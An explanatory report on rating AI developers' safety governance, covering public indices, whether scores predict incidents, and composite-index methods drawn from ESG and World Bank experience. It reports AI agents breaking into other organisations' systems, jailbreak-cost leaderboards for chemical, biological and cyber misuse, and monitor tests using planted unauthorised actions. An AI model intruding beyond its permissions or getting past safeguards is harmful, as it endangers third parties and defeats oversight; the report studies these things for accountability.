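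The rankings differ more when the ratings measure different things. DeepSeek and Alibaba were in the middle group for transparency but near the bottom of the AI Safety Index. IBM came first for transparency but scored zero on protecting model weights, perhaps partly because it gives some of its models away. An insurer worried about theft and a researcher interested in training data could reasonably draw opposite conclusions about IBM.

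### What public evidence can show

A public rating is good evidence of what a company has disclosed and what it has committed to on paper. It is weaker evidence of what the company does, for much the same reason that an incident log understates incidents:

Practices credited = practices in place × share the company documents publicly

Suppose a rating credits only the practices for which a company publishes evidence. Developer N has 24 of 30 recommended practices but publishes evidence for only half of them, so it gets credit for 12. A competitor that has only 15 but documents them all gets credit for 15 and ranks higher. This method also assumes that everything a company publishes is true. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to make this assumption, and that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. It doesn't grade companies on how well they protect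 model weights from theft, because they rarely disclose enough.

Reporting by journalists and former employees can reveal some of the conduct that a company's own documents leave out. Meta's whistleblowing policy received reasonable marks for quality, but reviewers lowered the company's grade because it had enforced a non-disparagement agreement and suppressed dissent in other cases. However, a little-known company may escape criticism because nobody has investigated it.

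An auditor can still save time by starting from a rating. If Developer N scored zero on having a board risk committee, the auditor can ask for the committee's charter and find out on the first day whether the committee exists.

### Whether the ratings predict safety

The December 2025 edition of the AI Safety Index gave its two highest scores to Anthropic and OpenAI. By the end of July 2026, models from both companies had broken into other organisations' systems. The index came out before that summer's break-ins, so its grades can serve as predictions, and at face value, higher scores went with worse outcomes.

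But this comparison is weak evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI ran some of the most capable agents in the world, so they had more opportunities for such an incident. They also published accounts of what happened, while another company might have missed an incident or kept it quiet. Suppose one developer's agents work for 10 million hours and cause 4 known incidents, while another's work for 500,000 hours and cause no known incidents. At the first developer's rate, the second would have 0.2 incidents on average and an 82 per cent chance of having none. Even if the second developer's agents were five times as dangerous per hour, it would still have a 61 per cent chance of having no publicly known incidents if it disclosed only half of them.

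Tests that treat every company's models alike avoid the problem of unequal disclosure. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, measured what it would cost an attacker to get reliable help from four models with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models held, while those of Google's and xAI's each broke for under $300. This matches the AI Safety Index, which ranks Anthropic and OpenAI above the other two, but two models picked at random from the four would also match it one time in six.

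Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers far more models, with 78 reports and 17 benchmarks whose questions the company keeps private so that developers can't train on them. In November 2026, a single attempt to bypass the safeguards against chemical misuse had a 1.4 per cent chance of success on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent on Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Whitehead (2026) reports in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that open models did worst. This also roughly fits the index, where several developers of open models are in the lower half. However, both sets of tests assess models, not whole companies. The index also uses benchmark results as indicators, so some agreement with other benchmarks is almost guaranteed.

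A fair test of whether a rating predicts incidents would remove its outcome indicators and fix the remaining scores before the counting period begins. Every company would use the same definition of an incident, and an independent party would estimate how many incidents each had missed. The researchers would also need the number of hours agents worked, with separate figures for agents with broad permissions or dangerous capabilities.

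Researchers would need more cases than now exist to test whether ratings predict incidents. With nine companies, a correlation between ratings and incident rates would have to be about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. If the true correlation were 0.3, researchers would need about 85 companies to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. They could instead divide companies into a higher-rated and a lower-rated group and compare incidents per agent-hour. If both groups ran agents for the same number of hours and the higher-rated group had half the incident rate, researchers would need about 70 independent incidents to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. California's lawsuit alleges 80 incidents at OpenAI, but there are no comparable lists for its competitors.

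Outside testers could get results sooner by planting the same kinds of unauthorised action at several developers and comparing what share each company's monitoring caught. Because they could plant hundreds of actions instead of waiting for incidents, this would measure each company's controls precisely, even with only nine companies. But companies that refused to take part would probably include some of those with the weakest controls.

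## Combining indicators into a governance index

The main public ratings of AI developers give each company one grade or percentage, and Developer N's insurer may ask its auditor to do the same. With a single score, a buyer can compare twenty suppliers in a minute, an insurer can set a premium, and a newspaper can publish a ranking, but none of them can tell from the score which control failed.

### Whether to combine at all

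Suppose the auditor gives Developer N 95 out of 100 for release approval, 40 for monitoring and 78 for incident response. The auditor could report these scores in four ways.

| Form | What the insurer would read | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | "Developer N scores 71." | Hides the poor monitoring |
| Profile | "Release approval 95, monitoring 40, incident response 78." | Leaves readers to decide what matters most |
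| Pass/fail minimums | "Developer N fails the minimum for monitoring, because its monitor caught 70 per cent of planted actions and the minimum is 90." | Treats a narrow failure like a disastrous one |
| Opinion with exceptions | "Developer N's controls worked last year, except that its monitor missed 30 per cent of planted actions." | Depends on judgement and is hard to compare across companies |

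Statisticians disagree about whether to combine indicators, according to the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Some believe that a summary number can capture something real and will get the attention of the press and politicians. Others would stop at a well-chosen set of indicators because they consider any weights for combining them arbitrary. The handbook endorses neither view, but it warns that a composite can disguise serious failings and make it harder to see what to fix.

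For an audit of a single company, the opinion with exceptions is the best of the four. Financial auditors already use this form. If they find a serious error in one part of the accounts, they approve the rest and name the exception. If they find serious errors throughout, they reject the accounts as a whole. If they can't get enough evidence, they decline to give an opinion. Developer N's auditor could do the same, attach the profile, and set minimums for the few controls whose failure could be catastrophic.

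An index is worth building only when auditors have examined several developers in the same way and someone needs to compare them. Suppose the insurer now covers a dozen developers and wants such an index.

### Defining the concept and selecting indicators

The handbook's first step is to define what the index measures. The OECD says composite indices too often mix inputs with outputs. An innovation index, for example, might add research spending to the number of new products. If the index is meant to measure innovation performance, only the products should count, perhaps divided by the spending.

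The insurer must also decide what the index is meant to measure. If it measures how well developers prevent harm, the number of safety staff doesn't belong in it, since a company that prevents the same harm with fewer people has done no worse. Staff and authority do belong in an index of capacity to handle a future emergency. If the index measures "safety governance" with no further definition, a company could make up for bad results with a large department.

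The next step is to select indicators that are relevant, sound and available for every company, and to adjust them for size where necessary, for example by reporting incidents per million agent-hours. The selection also depends on how the indicators relate to the concept being measured.

Some indicators reflect a single underlying quality. Suppose the auditor asks staff five survey questions about whether managers listen to objections. If managers became more willing to listen, all five answers should improve, so the answers should correlate strongly across companies. A common check is Cronbach's alpha, which for *k* standardised indicators with an average correlation of *r* is

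α = *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Cronbach's alpha for five questions with an average correlation of 0.5 is 0.83, which suggests that the questions measure the same thing. If the average correlation is 0.1, alpha is only 0.36, and the auditor should suspect that some of the questions measure something else.

Other indicators constitute governance instead of reflecting it. Release approval, monitoring, incident response and the security of model weights are separate parts of governance, and a company may do one well and another badly. These indicators don't need to correlate, and an auditor who insists that they should can make the index worse. Suppose the first three have correlations of 0.7 with each other, but none of them is correlated with security. Alpha for all four is 0.68. Dropping security raises it to 0.88, but the index then no longer covers protection against theft. The first component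 in a principal component analysis would also exclude security, by giving it a weight of zero.

High correlation between indicators of this second kind can be a sign of double counting. In an index of firms' readiness for e-business, the OECD found a correlation of 0.88 between the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website. It advises considering what the two indicators mean before removing one. "Tests finished before release" and "test report signed before release" probably record the same event, so the insurer needs only one. Monitoring and incident response are different controls, so the index should keep both even if good companies tend to have both.

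### Missing data

Some developers will not report every indicator. Suppose the index has five equally weighted indicators. Developer N scores 80 on three and withholds the other two, while a competitor scores 60 on all five.

If the insurer counts the missing scores as zero, Developer N gets 48 and ranks below the competitor. That ranking may be wrong, because Developer N might have scored 80 on the two missing indicators too and withheld the scores to protect its security. The index would then be measuring disclosure instead of governance. If the insurer leaves the missing scores out, Developer N gets 80 and ranks first, even if it withheld two scores of 20 and its true average is 56. Every company would then have a reason to withhold its worst results.

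Neither rule is neutral. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022), a study of company ratings, sets missing scores to zero in part of its analysis and acknowledges that this assumes missing data indicate poor performance. Statisticians can also estimate missing values from the other data, and can make several estimates of each to show the uncertainty. But most of these methods assume that whether a value is missing doesn't depend on the value itself. A company that hides bad results breaks that assumption, and a dozen developers would provide too little data for good estimates anyway.

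A more honest method is to report the range. Developer N's score is 48 if both missing values are 0 and 88 if both are 100, so the evidence doesn't show whether it is better than the competitor. The auditor should also record why each value is missing:

- If the indicator doesn't apply to the company, the auditor can leave it out and spread its weight over the others.
- If the company refused to supply it, the auditor should name the refusal and withhold the overall score when the subject is critical.
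- If the auditor ran out of time, the company shouldn't lose points.

An index also needs a minimum amount of evidence. Transparency International's *Short Methodology Note* explains that its Corruption Perceptions Index includes a country only if at least three sources assess it.

Missing data can distort comparisons over time too. If Developer N stops reporting its worst indicator, its average rises even if nothing else has changed. The World Bank gives a similar reason for not extending its Worldwide Governance Indicators, which rate how well countries are governed, to years before 1996. Several sources did not exist then, so a country's score could change only because the set of sources had changed.

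### Scaling

Before combining hours, percentages and counts, the insurer has to put them on one scale. Two common formulas are

min–max score = 100 × (*x* − worst) ÷ (best − worst)

z-score = (*x* − mean) ÷ standard deviation

Min–max scores and z-scores both depend on which companies are in the group. Suppose staff at Developer N take 13 hours to review a flagged event, and the other developers take between 1 and 25 hours. Developer N's min–max score is 50. If a developer that takes 97 hours joins the group, Developer N's score rises to 88, even though its staff work no faster. Min–max scaling can also exaggerate trivial differences. If every developer monitors between 98 and 99 per cent of its sessions, one percentage point produces a 100-point difference in scores. With z-scores, an extreme result on one indicator can have a large effect on the total.

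Fixed reference points avoid most of this. If 48 hours scores 0 and 1 hour scores 100, Developer N gets 74 whoever else takes part. The World Bank made a similar change to its country ratings in December 2025, when *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (Jiang, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduced a 0–100 scale anchored to fixed benchmark countries. Auditors of AI developers have to choose the anchors themselves, and should do so before seeing the results. The tolerances that managers and auditors have already agreed for each control are a good starting point.

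### Weighting

Most composites give every indicator equal weight, so the weight of each subject depends on how many indicators it has. If an index has ten input indicators, five process indicators and one outcome indicator, inputs get 62.5 per cent of the total weight and outcomes get about 6 per cent. The insurer can avoid this by weighting the three groups first and then dividing each group's weight among its indicators.

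Experts can also set the weights. In a budget allocation, each expert divides 100 points among the indicators, and the index uses the average for each indicator. The OECD recommends this for at most 10 to 12 indicators, since experts become inconsistent when there are more. It also warns that experts may give points to whatever needs urgent attention instead of what matters most. For example, a panel convened soon after a break-in might put too much weight on security.

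A third method, called "benefit of the doubt", gives each participant the weights that give it the highest score. Participants then can't complain that the weights are unfair to them, but an AI developer with excellent policies and frequent incidents would be judged mostly on its policies.

The choice of weighting method can change the ranking substantially. The OECD applied five weighting methods to the same data on technology in 23 countries. Finland came first every time, but South Korea ranked anywhere from second to sixth, and Norway from fifth to sixteenth.

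In a weighted average, the weights determine how large a gain on one indicator offsets a loss on another, although people usually think of them as measures of importance. If security and board oversight have equal weights, a developer that loses 10 points on security can make them up by gaining 10 on board oversight. Before accepting the weights, the insurer should ask whether it would accept that trade.

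### Combining

If *x*ᵢ is a company's score on indicator *i* and *w*ᵢ is the indicator's weight, and the weights add up to 1, the two usual formulas are

arithmetic mean = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃

geometric mean = *x*₁^*w*₁ × *x*₂^*w*₂ × *x*₃^*w*₃

Suppose Company A scores 90 on inputs, 80 on processes and 10 on outcomes, while Company B scores 55 on each. With equal weights, A ranks first on the arithmetic mean (60 to 55), but B ranks first on the geometric mean (55 to about 42) because a very low score reduces the geometric mean much more than the arithmetic mean. The table adds a third company and a second set of weights, with 25 per cent each for inputs and processes and 50 per cent for outcomes.

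| Company and scores | Arithmetic, equal weights | Geometric, equal weights | Arithmetic, outcomes double | Geometric, outcomes double | Range of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 90, 80, 10 | 60.0 (1st) | 41.6 (3rd) | 47.5 (3rd) | 29.1 (3rd) | 1 to 3 |
| B: 55, 55, 55 | 55.0 (2nd) | 55.0 (1st) | 55.0 (1st) | 55.0 (1st) | 1 to 2 |
| C: 70, 55, 35 | 53.3 (3rd) | 51.3 (2nd) | 48.8 (2nd) | 46.6 (2nd) | 2 to 3 |

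Company A can rank first or last without changing its conduct. A newspaper that printed only the first column would report that it is the safest of the three companies, although its results are by far the worst.

The formula also affects what companies will work on. Under the arithmetic mean with equal weights, A gains 3.3 points whether it raises its outcome score from 10 to 20 or its input score from 90 to 100. Under the geometric mean, A gains 10.8 points from the same outcome improvement but only 1.5 from the input improvement, so it has a much stronger reason to fix its main problem.

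However, the geometric mean also magnifies errors in low scores. Outcome scores may depend on a handful of incidents, so A's 10 could partly be bad luck. A single zero reduces the whole score to zero, which makes it especially dangerous to count missing data as zero. An insurer that refuses to let good paperwork offset weak security can say so more directly by setting a minimum for security and averaging only the companies that meet it. (The AI Safety Index allows such offsetting between its domains.)

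### Testing the result

The handbook recommends repeating the calculation with other defensible choices and publishing the range of ranks. One way it describes to vary the weights is to draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each indicator, divide each number by their total, and repeat this 10,000 times. With these weights, A would score higher than B about 65 per cent of the time under the arithmetic mean but only 25 per cent under the geometric mean. The insurer can't say which company is better until it decides how far good inputs and processes should make up for bad outcomes.

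The same test can cover the other steps. The auditor can remove one indicator at a time, change the scale, or try different values for missing scores, and see which choice changes the ranks most. The Joint Research Centre's *COIN Tool* implements many of the handbook's recommendations, so a small audit team wouldn't have to write all the calculations. A ranking that stays stable in every test may still be wrong if all the versions rely on the same bad data.

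### Why ratings of companies' conduct disagree

Investors have used environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings of companies since the 1980s. Berg and colleagues compared six raters' scores for the same 924 companies in 2014. The correlations between raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, compared with about 0.99 for credit ratings, which measure the more clearly defined risk of default. Agreement was lowest on governance, where the average correlation was only 0.30. (The corporate governance ratings that Daines and colleagues studied agreed even less.)

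To find out why, the researchers sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water use and labour practices. They then estimated how each rater weighted the categories and divided the disagreement into three parts:

| Source of disagreement | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | One rater judges labour practices by staff turnover, another by court cases | 56 per cent |
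| Scope | One rater considers lobbying and another doesn't | 38 per cent |
| Weights | Both consider lobbying, but one gives it more weight | 6 per cent |

Raters disagreed even about simple facts. The correlation between them was only 0.59 on whether the same person is a company's chief executive and chair, which should be a matter of public record. The ratings also showed a "rater effect", in which a company that did well in one of a rater's categories tended to do well in that rater's others. This effect explained 15 per cent of the variation in category scores, after allowing for the company and the category.

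The shares depend partly on the researchers' own categories. If they had compared only identical indicators, they would have found none in common and attributed everything to scope. But they got similar results with categories from an independent standard, and with data from 2017. Weights matter most for companies with very uneven scores, such as Company A, whose rank depended heavily on them. Most of the 924 companies probably had less uneven scores than A, which could explain why the share for weights was small.

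The insurer should agree on how to measure each indicator before debating weights. For example, every assessor should use the same definition of "time to human review". Each subject should also have its own assessors, so that a good impression of a company's release process doesn't raise its security score.

However, a single compulsory standard could go too far. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising ESG ratings because doing so would "set in stone an imperfect measure" that companies could manipulate, and would discourage research on better ones. The insurer could keep its definitions unchanged for perhaps two years and test possible replacements alongside them.

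### Margins of error in ratings of countries

The Worldwide Governance Indicators cover more than 200 economies and six dimensions, including the rule of law and control of corruption. They combine 35 existing sources that record the perceptions of experts, households and businesses. *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (Kaufmann and Kraay, 2024) describes a statistical model that puts the sources into common units, takes an average that gives more weight to more precise sources, and produces a margin of error for each estimate.

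The model treats each source as the true quality of governance plus an error. Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 1 across the group, and the error of source *k* has a variance of *v*ₖ. If the errors are independent, the standard error of a country's score is

1 ÷ √(1 + 1/*v*₁ + 1/*v*₂ + …)

If three assessors rated AI developers in this way, each with an error variance of 0.5, each developer's score would have a standard error of 0.38. Two developers' scores would have to differ by about 1.05, more than a standard deviation, before the insurer could be 95 per cent confident that one was better. With nine assessors, a difference of about 0.64 would be enough. But if all nine read the same published documents, their errors would not be independent, and a difference of 0.64 would be too small. Kaufmann and Kraay found no clear evidence of this problem in their country data. It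 is more of a concern in rating AI developers, because public ratings of them already share indicators and evidence.

The World Bank doesn't combine the six dimensions into one score. Jiang and colleagues explain that an overall index would be too broad to interpret meaningfully. Many sources also feed into several dimensions, so some of the correlation between dimensions comes from shared data. This makes it hard to calculate a margin of error for an overall score.

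According to an online encyclopaedia entry on the *Worldwide Governance Indicators*, critics also find them too complex, because the corruption measure draws on 24 sources in combinations that vary between countries. They call the choice of questions arbitrary too. For example, the indicators use a survey question on whether environmental rules hurt competitiveness, but ignore questions in the same survey that would give high ratings to countries with strong environmental protection. Critics also object that no theory of good governance underlies the scores. Kaufmann and Kraay found that equal weights give very similar results, which partly answers the charge of arbitrariness but doesn't show that the sources include the right questions. The World Bank (2025) itself warns that the indicators are often too coarse to guide specific reforms.

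Critics also say that users often overlook the indicators' limitations. An insurer's index should therefore publish margins of error beside the scores and place developers in the same band whenever the difference between them is within the margin, so that nobody can quote a rank that the evidence doesn't support. It should also publish the component scores, so that a developer can see what to fix.

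### The end of Doing Business

The World Bank's Doing Business report ranked up to 190 economies by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. Governments cared a lot about their rankings. In 2012, Russia's president set a target of moving from 120th place to 20th by 2018.

In August 2020 the Bank paused Doing Business because of irregularities in its data. A review found improper changes affecting four countries in the 2018 and 2020 editions. China had ranked 78th in the 2018 edition when it should have been 85th, and Azerbaijan had ranked 34th in the 2020 edition when it should have been 28th. A law firm hired by the Bank reported in September 2021 that senior leaders had pressured staff over China's ranking while the Bank was seeking support for a capital increase. One of the leaders named by the firm rejected its findings about her. The Bank then discontinued Doing Business.

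China moved seven places because its overall score changed by less than one point. When many participants have similar scores, someone can improve a rank by altering only a few entries. A sensitivity test wouldn't reveal the changes, because every version of the index would use the altered data.

The people who calculate an index should be independent of anyone who gains from a particular rank, and every change to the data should be visible. The insurer's sales staff, for example, might want a good score for a large client. An outside team should lock the raw data before anyone calculates a rank, and record who made any later correction and why. Another team should be able to reproduce the ranking from the locked data. The World Bank now publishes the source data and code with each annual release of the Worldwide Governance Indicators. AI developers would not allow security details to be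 published, but a second auditor could repeat the calculation in private, as with redacted evidence.
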